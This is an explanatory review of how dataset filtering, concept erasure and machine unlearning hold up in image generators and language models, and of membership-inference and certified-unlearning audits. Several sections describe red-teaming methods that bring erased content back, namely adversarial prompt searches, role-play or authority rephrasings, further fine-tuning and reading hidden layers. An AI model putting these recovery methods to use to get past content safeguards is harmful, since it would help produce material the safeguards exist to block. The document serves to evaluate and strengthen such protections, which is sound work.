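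Creţu and colleagues tried more than 20 automatic ways of detecting children in captioned pictures. The best found 94 per cent of the pictures with children, but wrongly flagged 35 per cent of those without. They then used this detector to filter two training sets. They estimate that at least 9,800 pictures of children remained in the smaller set, which had 2.3 million pictures. In the larger set, which had 34.3 million, the detector found only 87 per cent of the pictures of children, and about 519,000 remained.

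They then trained models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data, with the same initial weights, order of pictures and random noise. This comparison is close to ideal, except that the models trained on filtered data had still seen the pictures the detector missed. Since testing with abuse material would be illegal and unethical, they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, and asked human raters whether the generated pictures showed a child wearing glasses.

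Filtering made such pictures only slightly harder to produce. A user needed at most 12 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of getting one, so more than a fifth of attempts succeeded. Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, puts the extra effort at up to about ten attempts and quotes Creţu as saying this is "not hard enough to stop a determined user". The filter did change what the models had learned, since raters judged the children in the pictures to be at least six years older than those from the unfiltered models. But further training restored the ability almost completely, with one extra attempt needed for the smaller dataset and none for the larger.

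A better detector would not solve this last problem. Creţu and colleagues tested what perfect filtering would achieve, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a cartoon character that first appeared after the model was trained and so could not have been in its training data. No prompt they tried produced the character. After further training, 87 of 100 test pictures showed the character wearing glasses. They conclude that filtering gives limited protection when a company keeps the weights to itself and none when it publishes them.

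Art styles behave similarly. For *Opt-In Art* (2024), Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues trained a generator on about nine million photographs after filtering out nearly all paintings and drawings. It then learned painters' styles from a few examples of each. In 76 per cent of comparisons, people thought its pictures matched the artist's style better than those Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from the artist's name alone. A stronger method built on Stable Diffusion did better than Ren and colleagues' model, so earlier exposure to art still helped. Ren and colleagues conclude that keeping artists' work out of the training data may not be enough to protect their style.

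Broad filtering also removes things it was not meant to remove. Creţu and colleagues' filter deleted about 27 per cent of each dataset. Models trained on the filtered data depicted mothers as older women, and the model trained on the larger set, which contained only pictures with faces, was worse at depicting playgrounds. A filter with fewer false matches avoided some of these effects but caused others. An even broader filter can be more effective. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier model trained without pictures of people, whose developers could not get it to draw a person, but few users would want such a generator.

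A child wearing glasses is a much simpler subject than the material the filter is meant to prevent, and Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that results for the two could differ. They also used models that were small by commercial standards, and they expect filtering to protect larger models even less, because the same detection rate would leave more pictures of children in the data. They tested filtering alone, but a company running a closed service would probably combine it with other safeguards.

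The company could delete every picture it can find of the woman at the party, and a model retrained on the remaining data might be unable to depict her. That would support the likeness claim on the day of release. But if the company publishes the weights, anyone with other photographs of her may be able to teach the model her face. Creţu and colleagues found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered models when they adapted both to depict specific people. The company can therefore keep a promise that the model cannot depict her only while it controls who may train the model further.

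## Stress tests of models made to forget

A company that wants to remove content from a finished image generator will usually try to change the model's weights instead of training a new model. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this, and they stress-test the results by trying to get the removed content back.

### Ways of changing a trained model

Training lowers a model's loss, its error on the training items. The most direct way to undo training is gradient ascent, which changes the weights to raise the loss on the forget set. It has no natural stopping point, and it also changes weights that the model needs for other pictures. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, measured this damage by asking for pictures of subjects that nobody had tried to remove. A classifier recognised the right subject in 52.2 per cent of the pictures after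 gradient ascent, compared with 75.0 per cent after a gentler method.

A developer can also ignore the forget set and continue training on the retain set, hoping that the model gradually forgets data it is no longer trained on. This protects the model's other abilities but doesn't target the forty copies of the party photograph, so they may stay memorized for a long time. Many methods therefore combine this training with raising the loss on the forget set, either by alternating between the two or by putting both goals into a single objective.

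Influence-based methods avoid most of this training. They estimate how the weights would have differed without the forget set, then make that change directly. The estimate works best for small changes, and it takes a lot of computation for large models. In *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025), this approach was about 1.5 to 6.5 times as fast as retraining on two sets of small images, but slower on a set of larger pictures of animal faces.

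Image generators can also be made to forget a concept by changing the layers that connect text to image. Stable Diffusion converts the user's words into numbers, which its cross-attention layers use to guide the picture as it forms. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes two common methods. ESD trains the model to steer away from a named concept, and one version changes only the cross-attention layers. UCE uses a formula to calculate new cross-attention weights, with terms that preserve other concepts. Cross-attention edits affect a small part of the model. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cross-attention weights that read the text make up 2.23 per cent of the main network in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.27 per cent in SDXL.

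### One objective in symbols

Hernandez Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026), in *PIU*, remove a person from Arc2Face, a generator that draws faces from photographs instead of names. A face-recognition program turns a photograph into 512 numbers that describe the face, and Arc2Face draws new pictures of the same person from those numbers. The researchers train it to draw somebody else, a stand-in, when it receives the forgotten person's numbers. The training minimises

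L = L_forget + λ · L_keep

where

L_forget = average of ‖ε(z, t, f) − g‖²

g = ε₀(z, t, s) − η · [ε₀(z, t, f) − ε₀(z, t, s)]

L_keep = average of ‖ε(z, t, r) − ε₀(z, t, r)‖²

As in ordinary training, the model receives a noisy picture z at noise level t and predicts the noise. The original model's prediction is ε₀, and the altered model's is ε. The letters f, s and r stand for the face descriptions of the forgotten person, the stand-in and someone the model should still be able to draw. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences.

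L_forget is small when the altered model predicts g from the forgotten person's description. If η is 0, g is the original model's prediction for the stand-in. A larger η moves g further from the forgotten person. L_keep is small when the altered model's predictions for everyone else match the original's, and λ sets the weight of L_keep.

The researchers tested different values of λ on ten people and measured how closely the generated faces matched the intended person, where 1 is a perfect match. Before unlearning, the score was 0.76 for the people to be forgotten and 0.73 for others. With λ at 0, the forgotten people's score fell to 0.05, but everyone else's also fell, to 0.23, because the model had started drawing the stand-in for them too. With λ at 10, the score was 0.28 for the forgotten people and 0.71 for others. Raising λ to 20 increased the forgotten people's score to 0.38 and barely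 improved the score for others.

### What sharded retraining costs

SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, the exact method that retrains only the affected shards, avoids this trade-off by discarding the weights learned from the forgotten item. The developer trains a separate component on each shard, one slice of data at a time, and saves the weights after each slice. The system combines the components' outputs into a single answer. To delete an item, the developer restores the last weights saved before the component was trained on it and retrains from there without it.

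*IDSISA* (2026) reports deletion times for a small model that classifies CIFAR-10 images. SISA took 146.6 minutes to handle one request, while full retraining took 8 to 10 hours. Handling ten requests one at a time took 926.9 minutes (about 15 hours) with SISA, compared with 80 to 100 hours with full retraining. A developer who can delay deletions could collect all ten requests and retrain once, which would take less time than running SISA ten times.

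Smaller shards reduce the computation needed for each deletion, but each component is then trained on less data. In *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026), increasing the number of shards from 5 to 200 on a table of forest data made retraining a shard about 130 times faster and reduced accuracy from 72.0 to 70.6 per cent. The experiments used small classification tasks, and the loss could be larger for an image generator, which needs a lot of training data to produce good images.

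Most of this saving disappears when copies are scattered across shards, like the forty copies of the party photograph. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* tested the worst case, in which a deletion affects every shard, and found that SISA then took about as long as full retraining. The company did not train its model in shards anyway, so it will probably use an approximate method. Unless that method comes with a proven bound, the company needs tests to show that it worked.

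### Why a blocked prompt can look like forgetting

Researchers usually evaluate concept erasure by prompting the model and checking the images it generates, typically with a classifier. *Projected Gradient Unlearning* lists three requirements: the model should not generate the target, should not generate it from synonyms, and should still generate unrelated things properly.

All these tests examine how the model responds to a prompt, and a model can fail to draw what a prompt describes for reasons other than forgetting. Lu and colleagues point out that a generator given a string of random letters still produces a coherent picture. If a model asked for a dog produces a coherent picture without one, it may have lost the ability to draw dogs, or only the connection between the word and the animal. They call the first possibility destruction and the second avoidance.

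Lu and colleagues used several methods to erase ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then used software to search for other inputs that would make the model produce the erased concepts again. The table shows how often a classifier found the erased concept in the pictures and how often it recognised unrelated subjects.

| Method | Erased concept, asked for by name | Erased concept, after the search | Unrelated subjects |
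|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| ESD, other layers | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

Every method appears to work when the prompt names the concept. After the search, the concept returns in most pictures from the two methods that edit only the text connection. The methods that withstand the search degrade pictures of unrelated subjects the most.

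An edited model can resist one kind of search and still fail against another. In a further test, the original model began a picture of the erased concept and the edited model finished it. STEREO's rate rose to 21.2 per cent when the original model completed the first fifth of the generation. The task-vector model had resisted the search well, but it could still recognisably fill in a missing part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*.

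Tests that give the model part of a picture can also overstate what it retains. A generator that had never seen a church could probably complete a partial picture of one, because it would have learned to draw walls, windows and skies from other images. To separate memory from general skill, the tester needs to know how a model never trained on the concept would do on the same test. Lu and colleagues compare the edited models only with the unedited one, which shows how much the edit changed but doesn't provide that baseline.

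### Concepts that remain inside the model

Deng and colleagues tested other researchers' methods for erasing concepts, which were designed to resist hostile prompts. They added noise to pictures of the erased concept and had the edited model remove the noise without any text. For ten objects erased from SDXL, a classifier's confidence that the result showed the object was between 0.62 and 0.85 for the existing methods that had left the model usable. They conclude that these methods mainly break the link between the text and the concept, so the rest of the network can still reconstruct it.

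Their own method, AVCE, also edits the self-attention layers, which relate parts of a picture to one another and receive no text directly. It looks for inputs near the concept's name that could revive the concept, edits both kinds of layer to block those inputs, and then trains the model further. Removing one concept from SDXL took about 15 minutes on a single processor. The classifier's confidence fell to 0.18 for the ten objects.

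They also used three published kinds of attack that search for prompts to bring the concept back. The main reported result is that the attacks' success rate was 4.92 times lower with AVCE than with STEREO, the strongest existing method. The abstract attributes this figure to tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Flux, a newer generator, but it can be reproduced from the SDXL results alone. Across objects and explicit content, the six SDXL success rates add up to 434.4 for STEREO and 88.3 for AVCE, a ratio of 4.92. The same calculation for Flux gives 5.2. The paper has no table of attack results for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

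The comparison is weaker than it looks because STEREO had not erased the ten objects from SDXL. When the researchers asked for the objects by name, the classifier still found them in 72 per cent of the STEREO model's pictures, compared with 87 per cent for the unedited model. An attack that succeeds 68 per cent of the time against such a model has not recovered anything hidden. AVCE reduced the rate for ordinary prompts to 8 per cent, so it is clearly better at this task, but the 4.92 partly reflects how badly older methods handle ten objects at once on a larger model.

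There is reason for caution about the audit scores too. AVCE uses signals from a similar audit during training, so a good audit score is less surprising than a good score on the attacks. Deng and colleagues also report a second audit score, which they define as similarity to the original picture, but they treat higher scores as better, which is hard to reconcile with measuring removal.

After AVCE, the attacks still succeeded about 12 to 19 per cent of the time on SDXL and Flux. Ordinary prompts produced the erased objects in 8 per cent of pictures on SDXL and 16 per cent on Flux. At 8 per cent, someone who requested ten pictures would be more likely than not to get the object at least once, if each picture were independent. Deng and colleagues did not test attacks designed against AVCE, or whether further training would restore the concepts.

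### Evidence from language models

Tests on text models can use questions with definite answers, which makes it easier to say what the model should have forgotten. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, used 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. The researchers trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, on all the authors, then tried six ways of making it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Four methods changed the model's weights or internal workings, and the other two changed only what the model received along with each question.

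The main score, forget quality, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the model's answers resemble those of a model trained only on the authors to be kept. Most image studies lack such a reference model. Three of the four weight-changing methods (NPO, SimNPO and AltPO) scored between 0.919 and 0.999 for all three sizes of forget set. The fourth, RMU, scored between 0.466 and 0.765. The two methods that left the weights unchanged scored 0.006 or less when used to hide 20 authors.

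Gupta and colleagues then stress-tested the four weight-changing methods on the 40 questions about two forgotten authors. A second language model rephrased each question in eight general styles, such as role-play or a claim of authority, and revised the attempts that failed. An automated judge counted a response as a recovery if it revealed enough of the correct answer. The recovery rate was 72.8 per cent for NPO, 74.7 for SimNPO, 75.3 for AltPO and 84.3 for RMU, compared with 87.5 per cent for the model before unlearning. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO had near-perfect forget quality but lowered the recovery rate by only 12 to 15 percentage points.

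These rates are an unreliable measure of how many facts the models still knew. A person who checked ten of the judge's decisions agreed with seven, and two of the other three were wrong answers that the judge had counted as recoveries. One model described an author's parents as an architect and a journalist when they were a florist and a game developer, and the judge scored this well above its threshold. A model that had never read about the authors would also invent plausible answers, and the judge would presumably count some of them. The study gives no recovery rate for such a model, so readers cannot tell how much of the 72.8 per cent is memory.

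Some answers are hard to explain as guesses. For example, one model reproduced the exact words of the training data about a French literary prize that an invented author had won. The paper's main example, an author's birthplace, is less convincing because Kuwait City could be guessed from the name Al-Kuwaiti.

Plain questions translated into seven other languages led to measured leaks in only 2.95 per cent of cases. The researchers caution against comparing this rate directly with the others, because it was measured differently, by wording shared with the reference answer. There were no measured leaks in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese, but if the reference answers were still in English, a correct answer in another script would have shared little wording with them. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) describes the overall finding as a gap between "looking like information is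 forgotten and making it resistant to recovery".

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) looked for the information inside the model. A language model processes text through a series of layers, then turns the result into words. The researchers trained a small decoder on part of the forget set to read answers from each layer, and tested it on the rest. In one example, the correct answer was the year 2005. The model treated with NPO answered 2004, but the decoder read 2005 from a layer three before the end.

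They also prove that an unlearning method can, in principle, reduce the leakage in the output to zero by changing only the last step, while the earlier layers keep all the information. This is possible because the last step may be insensitive to certain changes in the layer before it, so information carried by those changes has almost no effect on the words the model produces. The proof does not establish that any particular method works this way, but the decoder results suggest that several do.

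### Making a model forget a face

Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues used their unlearning method to make Arc2Face, a face generator, forget 50 people, each in a separate run. The people came from a set of celebrity photographs that Arc2Face had been trained on. The researchers tested each result by giving the generator photographs of the forgotten person that they had not used for unlearning. The table shows how closely the generated pictures matched the intended person, with higher scores for closer matches.

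| Method | Forgotten person | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Arc2Face before unlearning | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| SISS | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| UCE | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| WID | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| PIU | 0.31 | 0.72 |

PIU makes the forgotten person much harder to recognise and hardly affects anyone else. WID does almost as well on the forgotten person but damages other people's faces. SISS, which was designed to remove particular training images, left a good deal of the person's likeness and damaged everyone's. This fits the earlier evidence that removing pictures and removing a likeness are different tasks. Even PIU may leave some resemblance, since its similarity score was 0.31 and the researchers chose stand-ins whose similarity to the forgotten person was about 0.2.

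Arc2Face is designed to draw anyone whose photograph a user supplies, so a reference model never trained on the forgotten person could probably draw them too. PIU therefore supports the likeness claim but not the weights claim. PIU also requires photographs of the person to be forgotten, about 15 on average in these tests. The woman would have to give the company more pictures of herself or let it keep the ones it had.

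*IREU* (2026) applies a similar idea to portrait generators that combine a user's photograph with a text prompt. It changes the part of the system that processes the photograph, so a photograph of a forgotten person no longer produces that person's face. This fits the woman's situation better than erasing a name, because the captions may never name her and anyone making fake pictures of her would probably start from a photograph.

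Most of the other work deals with celebrities. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for suppressing eight celebrities in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The method measures how strongly each word of a prompt points to the celebrity and weakens that signal before the picture forms. The aim is to suppress Barack Obama, for example, without affecting Joe Biden. Faces generated with and without the method, from the same prompts and starting noise, had an average similarity of 0.160 for the suppressed celebrities and 0.760 for related people.

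The result is promising but based on only 38 faces of suppressed celebrities and 56 of related people. The software could not find a face in about a fifth of the suppressed celebrities' pictures. The original model also drew some celebrities so inconsistently that two of its own pictures of the same person scored as low as 0.15 against each other. For those celebrities, a low score is weak evidence that the method worked.

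The choice of measure also limits who can be tested. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a celebrity classifier and tests it on prompts not used for unlearning. Such a classifier cannot score a private person it was never trained to recognise. Face-recognition similarity can be used for private people because it needs only a photograph for comparison, but someone still has to decide how low a score counts as a different person.

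### What further training brings back

People who download an image generator often train it further, for instance to draw their own dog. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested whether this accidentally undoes erasure. They used seven methods to erase guns from Stable Diffusion, then trained the resulting models on a few photographs of a dog. After one common kind of training, the rate at which guns appeared rose from 2 to 24 per cent for ESD and from 0 to 14 per cent for a method called Co-Erasing. UCE's rate barely changed, from 8 to 10 per cent.

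When the researchers also searched for prompts that would bring guns back, ESD's rate rose from 20 to 51 per cent and Co-Erasing's from 10 to 48. The erasure became less reliable overall, but a second kind of prompt search gave mixed results, and ESD's rate fell. *Projected Gradient Unlearning* cites a study by George and colleagues in which training on arbitrary concepts revived erased content in every method they examined.

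Li and colleagues' own method, SHACE, leaves unchanged the parts of the network that ordinary further training tends to preserve, on the theory that an erasure stored there would conflict with later training and be undone. After the dog training, its gun rate rose from 0 to 6 per cent, and its rate under the first prompt search rose from 10 to 16 per cent. A version without this protection started just as well, but its rates rose to 34 and 44 per cent, which is good evidence that the protection helps.

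Retraining on the erased subject has a larger effect. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), models that had forgotten Van Gogh's style were briefly retrained on pictures in that style. AdvUnlearn, a method built to resist hostile prompts, still suppressed the style in 72.5 per cent of pictures, down from 92. Four other methods suppressed it in only 1.5 to 18.5 per cent. Suppression by the paper's own method, CeFlune, fell from 99 per cent to zero.

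If a model made to forget guns can draw them again after retraining on photographs of a dog, it must have kept the ability, because those photographs can't teach it what a gun looks like. Retraining on pictures in Van Gogh's style can teach the style even to a model that never had it, just as Creţu and colleagues taught Stable Diffusion a cartoon character that was newer than the model. The style's return after such retraining therefore doesn't prove that the earlier erasure was superficial. The tester would have to compare how fast the erased model learns the style with how fast a reference model never trained on it does. If the erased model learns much faster, it had probably kept some of the style.

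Reisizadeh and colleagues ran a similar test on language models. Models treated with existing methods recovered much of the forgotten news content after a little further training on a small part of the forget set. The researchers' own method trains the model to defeat decoders at several layers. After retraining, it left word-for-word recall 61 per cent lower than SAM, a method designed to resist this kind of recovery, but recall of facts only 19 per cent lower.

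### Hosted models and downloadable weights

Defenders of these methods can object that most of the tests are unrealistic, because a person using a website can't read the model's internal layers, replace its starting noise with a half-finished picture or train it further. Shivam and colleagues take this position about their own method, which they intend for services where the provider controls the software. They write that it is "not a tamper-resistant removal mechanism" against anyone who controls the serving code.

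For a hosted model, this is a reasonable defence. A model edited with UCE still contains much of the concept, but in Lu and colleagues' tests it produced the concept in only 4.4 per cent of pictures when asked for it by name. A provider can also filter outputs, limit how many attempts each user gets and correct the model when someone finds a weakness. If the woman is worried that strangers might generate pictures of her on the company's website, these measures together could protect her well.

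Keeping the weights private does not stop every attack, since one of the three that Deng and colleagues used works without access to them. Shivam and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested their method on nudity. With prompts from a standard benchmark, detected nudity fell from 17.8 to 0.47 per cent of pictures, but with prompts designed to get around safeguards the rate was between 4 and 17 per cent. If a service lets users upload a photograph for editing or train a personal version of the model, some of the tests that looked unrealistic resemble normal use.

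The hosting defence supports a claim about the service, not the weights, and it fails once people can download the weights. A user who runs the model can switch off any suppression applied during image generation. Changes to the weights themselves are harder to reverse, but a user can weaken them unintentionally, as happened with the dog photographs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no existing method of this kind, including theirs, offers a general guarantee against deliberate retraining on the erased subject.

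Publishing an altered model also does not change copies of the original that people have already downloaded, such as those of Stable Diffusion 1.5, so people who have a copy do not need to break the erasure.

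## Statistical audits of unlearning

The stress tests look for removed content in the pictures a model makes. Statistical audits look for traces that a photograph can leave in the model without ever showing up in its pictures. For instance, the model may predict the noise added to that photograph slightly better than it would have without training on it.

### How membership inference works

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) studied the basic problem of using access to a model to decide whether a given record was in its training data. The simplest test for an image generator is to add noise to the party photograph, have the model predict the noise, and measure the error. Training lowers the error on training pictures, so a low error suggests that the photograph was one of them.

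But some images, such as a plain blue sky, are easy for any model and produce a low error whether or not the model trained on them. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tried the simple test on a small model that labels CIFAR-10 images. The test was right about 60 per cent of the time on an equal mix of training and unseen images. But of the 1 per cent of images with the lowest errors, where the test should have been most reliable, only 48 per cent were training images.

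Their own test, LiRA (short for likelihood ratio attack), compares each picture's score with scores for the same picture from other models:

1. The auditor trains many models on random selections of similar data, so that half of them train on the picture and half do not.
2. The auditor records every model's score for the picture and fits one bell curve to the scores from models that trained on it and another to the rest.
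3. The auditor gets the score s from the model under audit.
4. The auditor computes the likelihood ratio Λ = p(s | trained on the picture) ÷ p(s | not trained on it).

Suppose the error on the party photograph averages 0.10 in models that trained on it and 0.12 in models that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in both groups. If the company's model has an error of 0.10, Λ is about 7.4, which is fairly strong evidence that it trained on the photograph. If the standard deviation is instead 0.02, Λ is only about 1.6 for the same error.

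LiRA requires training many models for comparison. Carlini, Chien and colleagues trained 256 for most of their experiments. A version that needs less training uses only models that never trained on the picture and measures how unusual the audited model's score would be among them. It detected at most a fifth fewer training images than the full version.

### Why false accusations matter most

An auditor who reports that a photograph is still in a model is accusing the company of failing to remove it, so the test's positive results must rarely be wrong. Average accuracy doesn't measure this. Carlini, Chien and colleagues compare two hypothetical tests, one that identifies 0.1 per cent of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, and another that is right 50.05 per cent of the time about everybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but the second isn't reliable enough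 to support an accusation about any individual.

They therefore recommend fixing a very low false-positive rate and measuring how many training images the test finds at that rate. At 0.1 per cent, the simple test found none and LiRA found 8.4 per cent, although their overall accuracies were similar (59.4 and 63.8 per cent). *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) gives the same reason for focusing on low rates, namely that auditors need to keep false accusations of non-members rare.

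By the same numbers, a negative result is only weak evidence that an image was not in the training data. At that setting, LiRA missed more than nine in ten of the images that were. If it fails to flag the party photograph, the odds that the model trained on it fall by only about 8 per cent.

Researchers usually test unlearning by applying membership inference to the whole forget set. *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026) mixes forgotten images with images that were never in the training data and checks whether a test can separate them. One measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen forgotten image scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.50 means the test does no better than chance, as does finding 1 per cent of forgotten images at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. An AUC well below 0.50 is also a problem, because forgotten images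 still stand out if the unlearning method has pushed the error on them unusually high.

Unlearning that succeeds on the forget set can also make other people's images easier to identify as training data. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024), one method made membership inference work better on nearly 70 per cent of the retained images examined. Even full retraining can have this effect. In *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), Carlini, Papernot and colleagues removed the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that were easiest to detect and trained new models on the remaining 45,000. At a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent, they expected to detect 0.1 per cent of the remaining images but detected 0.6 per cent, because images that had been safe became exposed. A reassuring audit result for one person's photograph may therefore no longer hold after the company removes other people's pictures.

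### What a certificate promises

Certified unlearning limits what any test could detect, including tests that nobody has invented yet. Let U be the model after unlearning and R the model that a reference procedure produces from the retain set alone. Both are random, because training is. An unlearning method is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every forget set and every collection S of possible models,

Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ

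Pr[R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ S] + δ

For example, S could be all the models that a test flags as having trained on the photograph. The probability that the test flags the unlearned model is then at most e^ε times the probability that it flags the reference model, plus δ, a small allowance for rare exceptions.

Suppose δ is 0 and someone flips a fair coin to decide whether to give the auditor U, which was once trained on the photograph, or R, which never was. The odds start at 1 to 1, and the guarantee means that nothing the auditor sees can move them beyond e^ε to 1 in favor of either model. The auditor can therefore guess correctly with probability at most e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε).

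| ε | Best guess is right at most | Most that a test can detect at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 20.1% |
| 10 | 99.995% | over 99.99% |
| 50 | practically 100% | practically 100% |

A certificate with ε = 0.1 gives a strong guarantee. At ε = 3, the auditor could be right about 95 per cent of the time, and at ε = 50 the guarantee is useless.

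The definition covers any forget set, so forty listed copies get the same protection as one. This is stronger than ordinary differential privacy, the older guarantee behind the formula, which usually protects a single item. Under that guarantee, an ε of 0.1 for one copy could become 4 for all forty, and a guess could then be right 98 per cent of the time.

### The July 2026 audit

Sarmasarkar and colleagues built an audit that estimates ε from below. They tested it on a small model that labels CIFAR-100 images, which resemble CIFAR-10's but come in 100 categories, and on a small text model trained on Shakespeare. Neither is an image generator. In the CIFAR-100 tests, 40,500 images always stayed in the training data and another 4,500 were candidates for removal, divided into batches of one or more images. Each run had three steps:

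1. The researchers chose half the candidate batches at random, trained a model on them together with the retained images, and then applied the unlearning method to the chosen batches.
2. The auditor examined only the unlearned model and guessed which batches it had trained on and which it had not, skipping the least certain ones.
3. The researchers counted the correct guesses.

The auditor first carried out 50 practice runs and fitted bell curves to the scores, much as in LiRA. If unlearning works perfectly, about half of the guesses will be right. If more are right, the researchers calculate how large ε would have to be to make that many correct guesses plausible, which gives a lower bound on ε with 95 per cent confidence. With M possible selections of batches, the auditor can identify the right one with probability at most e^(2ε) ÷ (e^(2ε) + M − 1). The exponent is 2ε because the auditor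 compares unlearned models with each other, and each may differ from the reference by ε.

The table gives the bounds for a forget set chosen at random, for one drawn from largely different categories than the retained images, and for Shakespeare.

| Method | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, different categories | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based (an influence-based method) | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |
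| Alternating ascent and descent | 96 to 101 | 0 to 66 | 0.2 to 14.4 |
| Further training on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | 79.5 | 86 | 0.2 |
| Model clipping (certified) | about 0 | about 0 | not tested |

Rewind-to-delete, another certified method, also had very small bounds. It returns to an earlier saved version of the model, trains that version on the retain set and adds noise. Model clipping repeatedly shrinks the weights and adds noise before a final round of ordinary training.

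For the heuristic methods, most of the CIFAR-100 bounds are above 50 or 60, so no useful guarantee can hold in these conditions. The Shakespeare bounds are much lower, though a bound of 16 is still far too high for a meaningful guarantee. Gradient ascent scored 0.2 on Shakespeare but about 80 on images, so a low bound does not prove that a method works.

A bound of 80 covers the whole forget set at once, and slight traces of thousands of images add up, so the bound can be high even when the auditor often misjudges individual images. Inverting the published formula for gradient ascent gives about 66 per cent correct guesses on 3,000 images, and about 89 per cent on the 100 images the auditor was surest about. The method clearly left traces, but a guess about one particular person's picture could still easily be wrong.

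The Hessian-based method had the highest bound even though it comes with a certificate. The certificate's proof assumes that the training loss is convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl with one lowest point), which isn't true for neural networks. Adding ten times as much noise at the end lowered the bound from 142.5 to 0.2, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on new images from 51 to 19 per cent.

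The certified methods' success is less impressive than it looks in the table, because the gap between 0 and 80 comes partly from the test set-up. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested the heuristic methods with 4,500 batches of one image, but model clipping with only six batches of 750. With six batches, even perfect guesses could not give a bound above about 4. When they tested gradient ascent with nine batches of 500, its bound was at most 1.3. Using larger batches for the certified methods is defensible, because noise hides the traces of single images.

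Model clipping scored about 0 even with ε set to 100,000, which makes its certificate worthless, so the audit doesn't distinguish strong certificates from worthless ones. The model used for rewind-to-delete was only about 4 per cent accurate, so it had learned little that it could leak. The audit can also understate ε on much simpler problems. For a linear model with a certified ε of 10, the better of two audits gave a bound of 2.5.

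Only a large bound can refute a claim about ε, and strictly speaking it refutes only claims with δ = 0. The main calculation assumes that δ is 0, whereas the certificates allow a small positive δ. With thousands of batches, allowing even a δ of one in ten billion would make the test useless.

The audit tests an unlearning algorithm rather than a particular finished model. The auditor has to repeat training and unlearning with randomly chosen forget sets, and each run took 45 minutes to an hour even for these small models. Nobody is likely to train a commercial image generator sixty times for an audit. A company could let the auditor test its method on a smaller model, but the result would apply to the model it sells only if the method behaved the same way at full size and the company had actually used it on that model.

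### Tests on large image generators

An auditor with only the finished generator has to rely on membership inference alone, and many of the published success rates are misleading. *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (Liang and You, 2024) identifies two common flaws. Some researchers tested small models that had trained on the same images hundreds of times, while large generators may train on each image only once or twice. Others compared training images from LAION with unseen images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that look noticeably different, so a test could succeed by detecting which collection an image came from.

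Liang and You repeated the comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with unseen images from LAION itself. They set each test's threshold on one group of images, aiming for 1 per cent false positives, and measured the results on another. SecMI and PIA use the model's error, and GSA trains a classifier on the model's internal signals. The "blind" test is a classifier that uses only the images, not the generator.

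| Test | COCO: training images found | COCO: false positives | LAION: training images found | LAION: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecMI | 31.0% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| PIA | 34.2% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| GSA (first version) | 85.9% | 9.7% | 70.2% | 27.0% |
| Blind | 90.0% | 11.6% | 45.9% | 39.4% |

In a fair comparison, SecMI and PIA did no better than guessing. GSA detected a real signal, but relying on it would mean wrongly accusing the company in 27 per cent of cases, which is too often to support a complaint. The blind test, which doesn't use the model at all, beat all the others on the COCO comparison. A year later, *Noise Aggregation Analysis Driven by Small-Noise Injection* (2025) still used LAION images as members and COCO images as non-members.

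Newer tests do somewhat better. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that rewords a picture's caption in several ways and checks whether the generator's outputs still resemble the picture. The test assumes that a model associates a training picture with a range of similar descriptions. On four versions of Stable Diffusion, it had an AUC of about 0.66 and found 14 to 18 per cent of training images at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, while most of the older tests were close to guessing.

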